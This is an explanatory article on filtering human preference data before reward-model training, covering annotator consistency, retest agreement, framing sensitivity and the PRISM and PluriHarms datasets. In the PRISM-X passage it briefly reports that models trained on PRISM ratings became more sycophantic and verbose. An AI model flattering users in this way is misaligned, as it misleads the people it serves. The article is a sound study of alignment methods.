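# Filtering preference data before reward-model training: excluding inconsistent annotators and items, and what valid signal is lost

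## From human judgments to a reward model, and three rules for excluding data

Preference data are records of what people think of an AI system's outputs. A developer asks people which of two answers to the same question is better, or asks them to score answers out of 100, and collects many thousands of these judgments. The developer uses them to train a reward model, which can score any response, and then uses its scores to guide the training of a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

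Some of these judgments are unstable. The same person picks the other answer when asked again, or a change in wording that doesn't affect the substance shifts a score by thirty points. One remedy is to find and delete the unstable judgments before training. This removes noise, but it can also remove valid signal, meaning information about the preference that the developer wants the reward model to learn, because people with real preferences sometimes change their answers too.

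### How annotators give their judgments

Annotators are the people who give the judgments, and an item is what they judge, which can be a prompt, a single response, or a pair of responses. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes comparing responses as the common practice. The annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, usually on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no option for a tie. Developers then reduced those grades to a binary signal before training, so weak and strong preferences counted the same. A reward model trained on binary choices can learn that a preference is weak only from how often annotators choose each response.

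Other projects collect ratings. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, annotators score responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, they rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Developers can convert ratings of responses into comparisons. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, did this by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Converting ratings this way removes some of the effect of inconsistent scoring. If an annotator rates a response 80 the first time and 65 the second, it still ranks above a response rated 40. PluriHarms has no competing responses to pair, so findings about its ratings apply less directly to the comparisons used to train most reward models.

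Neither format produces labels like those in a mathematics dataset. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), annotators follow instructions, work under time pressure and may face ambiguity, and they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. As Lambert points out, the winning response need only be better than the other one, so both may be incorrect.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is typically a language model with one small extra layer, which outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Developers fit that number to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a rule under which the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

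$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.1 and B scores 0, the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 75% of the time. Scores of 6.1 and 5 give the same prediction because the gap is the same. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

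Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert gives the loss for a single comparison, the quantity that training reduces, as

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

When A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, a judgment for A adds 0.29 to the loss and a judgment for B adds 1.39. Suppose the data hold four judgments of this pair, three for A and one for B. The average loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.56 at a gap of 1.1, and 0.80 at a gap of 3. It is lowest at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, where the predicted probability that A wins equals the observed three in four. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how, in general, minimising this loss moves the predicted win probabilities towards the win rates in the human labels.

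The lone judgment for B therefore limits the gap between the two scores. If a developer deletes it, the loss on this pair keeps falling as the gap widens, with nothing in the pair itself to stop it. In practice, other pairs and training for only a single pass over the data restrain the gap. How much harm the deletion does depends on how the scores are used. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) questions why a model built for matches between players should suit text, and its answer rests mainly on order consistency, roughly the requirement that better responses get higher scores. Deleting the judgment hardly affects the order, because A scores higher either way. But the language model is trained using the scores themselves, so an inflated gap can push it towards a narrowly preferred response as strongly as towards a clearly preferred one.

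The four judgments could also come from one person asked on four occasions. Someone who chooses A with a probability of 75% has a weak preference for it. If each answer is an independent draw, this person will contradict their earlier answer 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). Someone who chooses A with a probability of 95% will still contradict themselves about one time in ten. Under the Bradley-Terry model, neither has made a mistake. A person with no preference who guesses will change answers half the time, which is not very far from 37.5%. The fitted gap cannot distinguish one person with a 75% preference from a group in which three people always choose A and a fourth always chooses B.

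In the conference paper *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept much of this. They call choosing an option 75% of the time a quantifiable weak preference and say that training on it can be defensible. They are concerned about answers that resemble a weak preference but have no preference behind them, or that follow surface wording or presentation order, which a reward model should not learn. Their formal appendix is stricter. It assumes that an annotator prefers one option, prefers the other, or has no preference, and that anyone with a preference should answer equivalent questions the same way with a probability close to 1. A person who chooses one option 62.5% of the time fits badly into that scheme, and much of the dispute over exclusion is about how to classify such people.

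### The three exclusion rules

In the part of the paper that gives guidance to practitioners, Ghafouri and colleagues propose three ways to filter data before training:

1. Exclude all judgments by annotators whose consistency scores fall below a threshold. One such score is retest agreement, the share of repeated items on which an annotator gives the same answer both times.
2. Exclude specific answers on items with high framing sensitivity, where ratings change with the wording although the substance stays the same.
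3. Exclude items on which the majority of annotators are inconsistent.

They describe filtering as conservative and warn that it "may discard valid signal along with noise". They consider it most appropriate when failures are localised, meaning that the unreliability comes from identifiable annotators or items. Their checklist also includes a qualitative review of flagged data before anyone excludes it. They offer down-weighting as a softer alternative, which keeps a judgment but reduces its influence on the loss.

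The three rules exclude different parts of the data, which can be arranged in a grid with a row for each annotator and a column for each item. Dropping an annotator deletes a row, so a person who is inconsistent about greetings also loses their say on medical advice. Dropping an item on which most annotators contradict themselves deletes a column, including the answers of the minority who were consistent. The rule on framing is ambiguous, because "specific responses" could mean only the answers that changed with the wording or every answer to the affected item.

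How much information is lost when a row is deleted depends on how many annotators judged the same item. To illustrate the overhead of their checks, Ghafouri and colleagues imagine a project of 10,000 items in which five annotators each judge a different 2,000. Excluding one annotator would remove a fifth of the items, whatever they were about.

### Four kinds of answer

The rules exclude data based on failed checks, but the paper's main proposal concerns what produced an answer. It sorts annotators' answers into four kinds, ranging from no signal to strong signal, and recommends how to treat each. In each example below, all from PRISM, one annotator scored the identical response more than once.

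| Kind | What lies behind the answer | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task demands it | A routine offer of help in reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or down-weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference that the annotator forms while answering, from whatever is salient | A user asked for a story about chicken and dumplings and got advice on writing a cookbook; scores of 100 and 50 | Improve the way of asking; interpret with caution |
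| Measurement artifact | A failure of the measuring process, such as careless reading | A response that only repeated the prompt received 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet a settled one | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person received 63 and 85 | Train on it; use methods that represent differing values |

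The cookbook case shows why the authors distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes. The advice could count as helpfully anticipating the user's needs or as failing to follow instructions. Both views are defensible, and the annotator may have held one the first time and the other the second. If so, the two scores carry partial information about what this person weighs in judging a response. For the greeting, the authors could think of no preference that would produce scores at both ends of the scale.

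Outright exclusion thus suits one kind of answer, and screening annotators may suit another, but a failed check does not show which kind of answer failed. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator had scored the same response to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart. They coded each case by the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria for judging the response conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, the kind for which they recommend exclusion first. Of the other 19, they classed 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

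The count is uncertain because the classification depended partly on whether the researchers themselves found a preference plausible. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 with subjective, value-laden or task-based content. They take this as support for their scheme, but they judged plausibility largely from the content, so much of the association was built into the classification. They call the coding interpretive and concede that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may look identical in the data.

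Annotators can be consistent and still judge something other than what the developer intended. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer the same way every time, so exclusion rules based on consistency will keep both, although at least one of them is using the wrong criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

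### The argument for exclusion

The paper does not lay out the case for deleting data step by step. Spelled out, it rests on three premises:

1. A failed check shows that the judgment carries no signal.
2. The fault lies in the annotator or item that the check has flagged.
3. The judgments that remain still represent the people whose preferences the developer wants.

The argument depends on all three. If failed checks often come from people with weak preferences, deleting their answers removes evidence that a choice was close, as with the lone judgment for B, even if the check has found the right person. If the unstable answers do carry no information, but the cause is a vague instruction that every annotator received, removing the worst scorers would fix neither the instruction nor the same fault in the remaining data. It would also discard those annotators' good judgments on other items.

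The premise about representation can fail even where the other two hold. Suppose six of ten annotators prefer A to B. The best-fitting gap is ln(6/4), about 0.4, which predicts a 60% preference for A. If a filter removes three of the annotators who chose B, the gap rises to ln 6, about 1.8, and the prediction to 86%. Perhaps the three were guessing, and six to one is the better estimate. Even then, removing them would distort the result if the filter tended to catch people from a group with its own view of the matter, because it would remove that group's real preferences along with the noise. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooled comparisons yield a score that reflects the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss, not a neutral "human preference". A filter changes the sample, so it also changes whose preferences the score summarises.

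### How little is public

Outsiders can test these premises on very few datasets. Lambert counts the collection of human preference data among the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Default contracts with data vendors often forbid buyers from releasing the data. For the latest models, even the balance between judgments by humans and by other AI systems is unknown.

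Disclosure law has so far added little detail. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) reviewed what OpenAI and Anthropic had published under it. Both companies list broad categories, including data from human evaluators, but neither identifies a specific dataset.

The best-documented recent exception is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which released more than 40,000 comparisons and described how the team filtered them. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale from −3 to 3, with a separate option for "neither response is valid". The team dropped any pair for which even one annotator chose that option. For the rest, they kept the three judgments closest to one another and discarded the pair if those three still differed by more than two steps. They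 then averaged the three judgments, rounded the result, and did not train the reward model on pairs that came out at zero, the near-ties. Agreement in the published data is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement), which the team attributes partly to the filtering.

All of this filtering is based on agreement between people. It could discard a judgment from an annotator who consistently held a minority view, yet keep a guess that happened to be close to the other annotators' answers. The published procedure does not compare annotators' answers with their own earlier ones. Most datasets would not allow that comparison anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used datasets rarely ask the same person to judge the same output twice.

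## Annotator consistency: what repeated judgments measure

Repeated judgments are scarce well beyond preference data. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consistency is Key* for checking whether annotators agree with themselves, and their review of published work found that researchers rarely report it. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) write in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks for generated text contain no such data for human judges, although reporting it is standard practice in essay grading and clinical diagnostics.

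### Retest agreement and chance

For choices between two responses, retest agreement is the share of repeated items that get the same answer both times, so someone who repeats 16 of 20 choices scores 0.8. Ratings from 0 to 100 rarely match exactly, so Ghafouri and colleagues count two ratings as the same if they lie within a tolerance, for example 15 points. With that tolerance, 80 agrees with 65 but not with 64. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of translation ratings, avoids the sharp cutoff by averaging the absolute difference between an annotator's two ratings of the same translation.

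Annotators can get a respectable consistency score without reading anything. Someone who flips a coin will repeat about half of their binary choices. On a 0–100 scale with a tolerance of 15, someone who picks numbers at random will match their earlier rating about 28% of the time, or about 61% if they pick only numbers between 60 and 100. Using a narrow part of the scale therefore tends to raise an annotator's raw score.

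The same problem arises when one answer is much more common than the other. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of two judges who both use the same one of two labels 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. For comparisons, a simple precaution is to swap the order of the responses in half of the repeated pairs. An annotator who always clicks the response on the left scores 100% if the repeated pairs keep their order and 0% if the order changes. Swapping half of them brings the score to 50%, the same as random clicking.

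### Agreement with other people

Retest agreement is easy to confuse with agreement between annotators. Suppose five people always choose response A and five always choose response B. Each has perfect retest agreement, but two of the ten picked at random agree only 44% of the time. That is slightly lower than for ten people with no preference who flip coins, who would agree with one another 50% of the time on average.

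*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports this stable kind of disagreement in a case study. Differences between annotators came mainly from lasting individual tendencies, and particular pairs consistently agreed or diverged. Filtering on retest agreement would not penalize annotators for these differences.

A developer can also compare annotators with its own researchers. When OpenAI recruited labellers for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, it screened candidates partly by checking how closely their answers matched the researchers' labels. This can help when the researchers know what the task requires. But it doesn't show whether candidates would give the same answers a week later, and it could reject someone who consistently held a different view of what makes a good response.

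### Consistent answers can still be wrong

High retest agreement doesn't make an annotator's judgments valid. Someone who always picks the longer response will repeat every choice, even if the order of the responses changes. A consistency filter will keep that annotator and drop a careful one who changes their answer on close cases.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured the gap between consistency and accuracy in language models that act as judges. Two small models each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human ratings. The nine people agreed closely with one another, so noise in their ratings is an unlikely explanation. Models can repeat scores for reasons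 that don't apply to people, so these results don't show how often a consistent human is wrong, but they do make it hard to treat repeatability as a stand-in for accuracy.

A developer needs evidence beyond the repeated answers to establish validity. Ghafouri and colleagues list several signs of a genuine preference besides stability over time: it should stay the same when the wording changes, fit with the person's related attitudes and predict their actual choices.

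### Why weak preferences lower agreement

Low retest agreement is just as ambiguous. Suppose an annotator chooses response A with probability p each time, and the two answers are independent. They can agree by choosing A twice or by choosing B twice, so

$$\text{expected retest agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If an annotator chooses A over B with probability p each time, the probability that two independent judgments match is 0.82 at p = 0.9, 0.625 at p = 0.75, and only 0.52 at p = 0.6, which is almost the same as the 0.5 expected from guessing. But a 60% preference is still real. Across a thousand similar judgments, it would produce about 600 choices of A and 400 of B, and a reward model could learn from that difference.

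Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator chooses the higher-scored response with probability 0.9 when the score gap is about 2.2, and 0.6 when it is 0.4. If two annotators have identical preferences and take equal care, but one receives pairs with the larger gap and the other receives pairs with the smaller gap, the first would repeat 82% of choices and the second 52%. Ranking them by retest agreement would mostly reflect how close their assigned pairs were.

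Annotation projects routinely create such differences. In PRISM, participants first rated answers from up to four different models and then, later in the conversation, pairs of answers from a single model. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) report in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that the answers from a single model were more alike and received closer scores. Repeated items from the later turns would therefore be a harder test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend drawing the repeated items at random and balancing them by type of content. This helps, but two prompts on the same subject can still differ greatly in how close their responses are. Giving every annotator the same repeated items would make the comparison fairer.

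The formula assumes that people don't remember their first answer. If they do, they may repeat it to be consistent, and a weak preference will look like a strong one.

### Recent retests of language-model outputs

The most relevant recent figures come from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which tested whether people like answers that draw on a chatbot's memory of them. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past questions on a five-point scale, with "about the same" in the middle. Ten returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

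Participants preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. When they had first called a response "much better", they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". Ignoring ties, the formula gives those rates for people who choose the preferred response about 85% and 71% of the time. Annotators therefore appear to have some idea which of their answers are unreliable. The evidence is thin, though, because with 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six, even before allowing for each participant supplying several comparisons.

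The researchers responded by building and testing their reward model on 291 pairs with clear preferences, out of 673 judgments in which the participant had preferred one response. This keeps the steadier answers but removes the evidence about pairs that people found close. Some of those slight preferences were probably real, because more than half survived the retest.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked annotators to rate how similar two model responses were, again on a five-point scale. In three sets of 24 repeated ratings, the annotators gave exactly the same score 16, 18 and 19 times (67% to 79%). This study measured similarity rather than preference, and matching the exact score is a stricter test than staying on the same side of the scale. Still, in both studies, people who were trying to do the task changed a substantial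 share of their answers. Many of them would fail a test that required near-perfect repetition as evidence of a real preference.

### Errors around a threshold

A project that excludes inconsistent annotators has to choose a pass mark, and the result is unreliable when there are few repeated items. With 20 repeated items and a pass mark of 14 matching judgments, an annotator whose true agreement rate is 0.8 will fail about 9% of the time. An annotator with a true rate of 0.6 will pass about 25% of the time.

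Suppose a pool contains 90 people with a rate of 0.8 and ten with a rate of 0.6. The rule would exclude about eight of the 90 and seven or eight of the ten, so roughly half of the people it removed would belong to the more consistent group.

The pass mark also treats weak preferences much like guesses:

| Chance of choosing A each time | Expected retest agreement | Chance of repeating at least 14 of 20 choices |
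|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 52% | 8% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% | 95% |
| 95% | 90.5% | More than 99% |

More repeats reduce random error. With 100 repeats and a pass mark of 70, the annotator with an expected agreement of 0.8 fails less than 1% of the time, and the annotator at 0.6 passes only 2–3% of the time. But a careful annotator judging close comparisons may have an expected agreement of only 52%, and more repeats make that annotator more likely to fail.

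For ratings, the developer also has to choose how far apart two scores can be. One method Ghafouri and colleagues suggest is to collect repeated ratings on clear cases, where any attentive annotator should agree, and set the limit 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference, which allows for ordinary imprecision. But value-laden questions are often contested, and if people vary more on contested items, a limit based on clear cases will be too strict for those items.

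### How many repeats, how far apart and at what cost

For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person. They suggest showing the repeats in a different session if possible, and otherwise after at least 20 other items, so that annotators can't simply recall their answers. For research on annotation itself, or for datasets that many others will use, they propose having the same annotators judge 20–30% of the items again after one or two weeks.

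Their example project has 10,000 items, five annotators and a budget of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgments, which cost $250 at $0.50 each. This gives 100 repeats per annotator, well above the recommended minimum.

Screening individuals by retest agreement adds proportionally the most work in datasets that recruit widely to represent more people, because each person rates only a few items. PRISM has 68,371 ratings from 1,500 participants, fewer than 50 each. Repeating 5–8% of them would give two to four repeats per person, far too few to judge anyone's consistency. At that rate, a person would have to judge 250 to 400 items to reach 20 repeats. Adding 20 repeats to PRISM's existing ratings would increase each participant's workload by more than 40%.

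The interval between judgments also affects retest agreement. A short interval lets people remember their earlier answers, while a long one gives them time to change their minds for good reasons. For example, someone who learns that a response contained an error and then marks it down is judging it more accurately, but their retest agreement falls.

### The repeated ratings in PRISM

PRISM did not include a planned retest, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to search it for repeats. They classified only 44 cases, all of which had failed the 15-point test, with an average gap of 35. They don't report how many identical cases stayed within 15 points, so large reversals could have been common in PRISM (if ten did) or rare (if a thousand did). Of the 44, 57% counted as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences, but these percentages don't estimate how common such answers are in PRISM, so a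 developer can't use them to decide how much data to exclude.

PRISM's scores may also depend on which responses were shown together. In the opening turn, participants saw up to four responses at once and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no numbers shown. Someone might reasonably rate a plain greeting near the top when the other three are worse and near the bottom when they are better. The score would change a lot even though the person's view of which greetings are best stayed the same. The published filtering steps match the prompt, the response and the model, but not the other responses on the screen.

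They also do not match the earlier conversation. In one of the 44 cases, a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" received scores of 100 and 50. The quality of that reply may depend on what the advice was.

That pair of scores could come from one screen. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses sampled from the same model, and for a short, formulaic reply the two samples could be identical. A participant who saw the same text twice might score one copy and ignore the other, leaving its slider at the default of 50. Ratings in PRISM cluster at 1, 50 and 100, and four of the nine PRISM examples in the tables of Ghafouri and colleagues include a score of exactly 50. Ghafouri and colleagues do not say whether any of the 44 cases came from a single turn, so this possibility still needs to be checked in the data.

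The short time between repeats makes the same check worthwhile. The PRISM task, including a survey, took participants 70 minutes on average, so most repeats were probably minutes apart. People are less likely to really change their minds over minutes than over weeks, so inconsistent answers are more likely to come from carelessness or a quirk of the interface. Some cases now coded as non-attitudes might then belong with measurement artifacts.

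Kirk and colleagues, who created PRISM, acknowledge that rating responses on a scale is more demanding than choosing between them and adds noise within each person's scores. They used ratings anyway because ratings also record how strongly people prefer one response to another.

The ratings were useful despite the noise. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 participants back two years later to compare models blind. The participants preferred models trained on PRISM ratings to a generic model, so the original ratings had captured something that still mattered to them. Adapting a model to each person's own ratings brought only a marginal gain over training on everyone's, which could mean that individual ratings were noisy or that people mostly wanted similar things. Training on the ratings also made the models more sycophantic and verbose, so the ratings partly reflected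 a taste for qualities that a developer may not want.

### Two incompatible counts

Ghafouri and colleagues also count inconsistent pairs across all of PRISM and report two very different results. In the main text, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) differ by at least 15 points. In an appendix, the count is 24,138 of 43,933 (55%). Both counts use a similarity threshold of 0.90, which they call the primary threshold in the appendix. They mention a wider pool of candidate pairs there, but never explain what changed or reconcile the two totals.

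The size of the larger pool, 43,933 pairs, suggests that it consists mostly of pairs in which one person rated different responses to the same prompt. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and four responses to each opening prompt make six pairs, which gives up to 48,066 such pairs. The actual number is somewhat lower because some models failed to answer. If so, a gap of 15 points usually means that the participant liked one answer better than another, which is what participants were asked to record.

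The appendix contains another hint that the pairs are not true repeats. If they were, people should contradict themselves less often as the items become more alike. But the inconsistent share stays between 54% and 55% when the researchers tighten the match from loosely similar prompts to identical ones, which they present as a sign of robustness.

The same problem is milder in the smaller pool. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 have identical prompts, but only 65 of those also have identical responses. In the other 70, the annotator scored responses that differed at least slightly.

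The paper reports that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of their similar pairs. It concludes that inconsistency is routine and not confined to a few unreliable people, which matters for exclusion. But that median can hardly come from the smaller pool. According to the appendix, earlier drafts found that only 26.55% of PRISM annotators had any inconsistent pair, so the median annotator would have had none. Until someone separates repeated responses from different ones, PRISM doesn't support the claim that the typical annotator is inconsistent.

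### The inconsistency ratio

PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, offers even less to work with, because its annotators never rated an identical prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore use a substitute that needs no repeated items. They sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and keep only labels on which three language models agreed. For every annotator and every theme with at least five of that person's ratings, they compute

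$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random groups of the same annotator's ratings}}$$

The random groups contain as many ratings as the theme. Dividing by their variance adjusts for differences in how much of the scale people use. The authors interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a ratio well above 1 as pronounced instability.

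Suppose an annotator rates five privacy prompts, two mild, one in between and two severe, at 10, 10, 50, 90 and 90, and rates five prompts about violence, all serious, at 70, 80, 80, 80 and 90. The variance of the privacy ratings is 1,600. Random groups of five from all ten ratings have an average variance of about 983, so the ratio for privacy is 1.6. The annotator appears unstable on privacy, but all the spread in those ratings comes from telling mild requests apart from severe ones, and the annotator might give exactly the same ten ratings if asked again tomorrow.

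Suppose someone else sees the word "privacy" and enters 90 every time without reading further. That person's privacy ratings have no variance, so the ratio is zero, the best possible score.

The ratio would measure inconsistency if all the prompts in a theme deserved about the same rating, but the paper assumes they don't. In a separate analysis of PluriHarms, it assumes that a graphic account of cruelty to a cat should get a higher harm rating than a milder one, and counts a large difference in that direction as consistent. Rating the prompts this way also increases an annotator's variance within the theme.

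The ratio varies much more between themes than between annotators. In the paper's statistical model, the variance is 0.036 between themes and 0.008 between annotators, with a residual variance of 0.026. Themes therefore account for about half of the total variance and annotators for about 11%. We would expect this if some themes contain a wider range of mild and severe prompts than others, but the model doesn't test that explanation.

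A high ratio can also come from carelessness, since the ratio for a person who enters random numbers tends towards 1. The ratio therefore cannot separate careless annotators from those who make careful distinctions. The paper's main result on exclusion, that removing annotators with high ratios raises the average harm rating, relies on this measure.

### No attitude, or a poor measurement?

Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about what unstable answers mean. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many of them had no attitude on the matter and had answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues adopt his idea of non-attitudes and cite later evidence for it, including findings that answers shift dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an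 option and that non-attitude answers don't predict behaviour.

In 1975 another political scientist, Christopher Achen, argued instead that nearly all of the instability came from vague questions and response categories. In his view, people hold fairly stable attitudes, and each answer records the attitude plus some measurement error.

The two accounts can be hard to tell apart. Suppose half of a group has firm preferences and always repeats them, while the other half guesses. On average, the group will repeat 75% of its binary choices. A group in which everyone has a preference and expresses it correctly about 85% of the time will also repeat 75% of its choices. Asking a third time doesn't help, because in both groups 62.5% of people will give the same answer all three times. The groups first differ at the fourth answer, when 56% of the first group and 53% of the second have never changed.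 Detecting a difference that small would take a large sample, and few annotation projects ask anyone the same question four times.

The right remedy depends on which account is correct. If everyone in the group has a preference but makes errors, taking the majority of three answers raises the share of correct ones from 85% to 94%, and excluding people would waste information. For annotators who are guessing, the majority of three answers is no more informative than one. Developers can learn more by changing the question than by repeating it. If clearer instructions make the same annotators more consistent on the same items, the original question caused at least part of the inconsistency. If many of them choose "no preference" when it is offered, that supports Converse's explanation for those items.

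Ghafouri and colleagues also cite the political scientist John Zaller, whose 1992 account does not fully fit either side. He held that people have a range of considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer based on whichever come to mind. An annotator who values both brevity and detail may pick the short answer three times out of four. Neither choice is a mistake, and better measurement would not reveal a fixed preference.

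## Framing sensitivity: when wording changes the rating

If people answer from whichever considerations come to mind, the wording they see can change their answers. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. Annotators may react similarly to the wording of a prompt, or of the question they have to answer about it.

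Framing sensitivity is how much ratings change when the wording changes but the substance doesn't. Developers can test for it with framing pairs, which are pairs of items that differ only in wording. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate an annotator's framing consistency the same way as retest agreement, except that the annotator judges two wordings instead of the same item twice.

An item's sensitivity can mean two things. One is the shift in the average rating between versions. The other is the share of annotators whose own rating changes by more than some amount τ:

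$$\text{mean shift} = \bar r_2 - \bar r_1 \qquad\quad \text{share changing} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_{a,2} - r_{a,1}| > \tau\,\big]$$

Here r_{a,1} and r_{a,2} are annotator a's ratings of the two versions, n is the number of annotators who rated both, and the bracketed term is 1 if annotator a's rating changed by more than τ and 0 otherwise. If half the annotators raise their ratings by 40 points and the other half lower theirs by 40, the mean shift is zero even though every annotator's rating changed. Ghafouri and colleagues measure an item's sensitivity by comparing the average or the whole distribution of ratings across versions. They don't say how large a difference would justify excluding the item.

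A change of wording can alter ratings without altering comparisons. If it raises the ratings of two competing responses by the same amount, annotators will still prefer the same one.

### The wording of the item and the wording of the question

Ghafouri and colleagues' examples of valid framing pairs include two kinds of change. One example changes the prompt from "Describe steps to hack a computer" to a request for steps to gain unauthorized access to a computer system. The others change the question to the annotator, from whether a response is helpful to whether it assists the user effectively, or from how harmful a prompt is to how dangerous it is.

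Wording changes in the annotators' question and in the prompt need different treatment because a reward model's input includes the prompt and the response but not the question. If a developer asks half the annotators about harm and half about danger, the model is trained on two sets of ratings for the same text and can only learn a score in between, which averages out the effect of the question's wording. If the prompt's wording varies instead, each version is a separate input, so the model may learn the effect of the wording and score the versions differently.

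Dropping items is also a poor remedy for a badly worded question, because the remaining items use the same question. And an annotator may have good reason to rate the same item differently on two questions. A request for fake reviews of a café could harm its owner but is hardly dangerous, so an attentive annotator might rate it 60 for harm and 10 for danger. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "harmful" and "dangerous" as a valid pair, but note that the words may have different associations. They reject a pair in which one question asks whether a response is accurate and the other asks whether it is accurate and complete, because the second adds a criterion.

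### Two ways to test for it

In one design, each person rates only one version of the wording. If a developer assigns the versions at random, the groups will be alike on average, and the difference between their average ratings estimates the average effect of the wording. But the developer can't tell whose rating would have changed with the other version, and effects in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

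This design also needs many people per item. Suppose ratings of an item vary between people with a standard deviation of 30 points, and five people rate each version. Even if the wording has no effect, the two averages will differ by 15 points or more about 43% of the time. With 50 people per version, this happens about 1% of the time.

In the other design, the same people rate both versions, ideally some days apart, so differences between people don't affect the comparison. If the difference between one person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 25 points, five people who each rate both versions will produce a false average shift of 15 points or more about 18% of the time. This design uses ten ratings, the same number as two groups of five. It also lets the developer see whether some people's ratings rise while others' fall.

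The drawback is that some of each person's change would have happened anyway, even with identical wording. If this instability is independent of the effect of the wording, the two add up:

$$\text{Var}(\text{change across wordings}) = \text{Var}(\text{effect of wording}) + \text{Var}(\text{change on identical repeats})$$

To separate the effect of wording from raters' ordinary inconsistency, the developer needs some people to rate the same wording twice. Suppose the change in a person's rating has a standard deviation of 25 points when the wording differs and 20 points when it is the same. The effect of wording then has a standard deviation of √(25² − 20²), or 15 points. Without the repeats, the developer would attribute all 25 points to wording.

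As with retests, the two ratings should be spaced apart. Annotators who recognise the second version may remember their first rating, and may also look for a difference because they assume there must be one. For high-stakes datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that every annotator rate both versions of 10–15% of items, in sessions separated by days.

For more ordinary projects, they suggest framing pairs for the same share of items, but their cost estimates look optimistic. In their example of 10,000 items, they allow two to four hours of skilled work to develop 1,000 pairs, or seven to fourteen seconds per pair, which is barely enough time to read both versions. They also say that showing different versions to different people requires no extra judgments, which is true if several people already rate each item. But each item in their example gets only one rating, so a second version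 would need at least one more, and a useful comparison would need dozens. Having a subset of annotators rate both versions adds 200 judgments in their calculation, or $100 at $0.50 each.

### Seven pairs in PluriHarms

The main evidence on framing comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which wasn't designed to study it. Each of 100 annotators rated the same 150 prompts in random order, so any two prompts were about 50 places apart on average. The task took a median of 65 minutes, including surveys. The researchers had excluded eight other people who failed at least one of three attention checks, so complete inattention is unlikely to explain most of the results.

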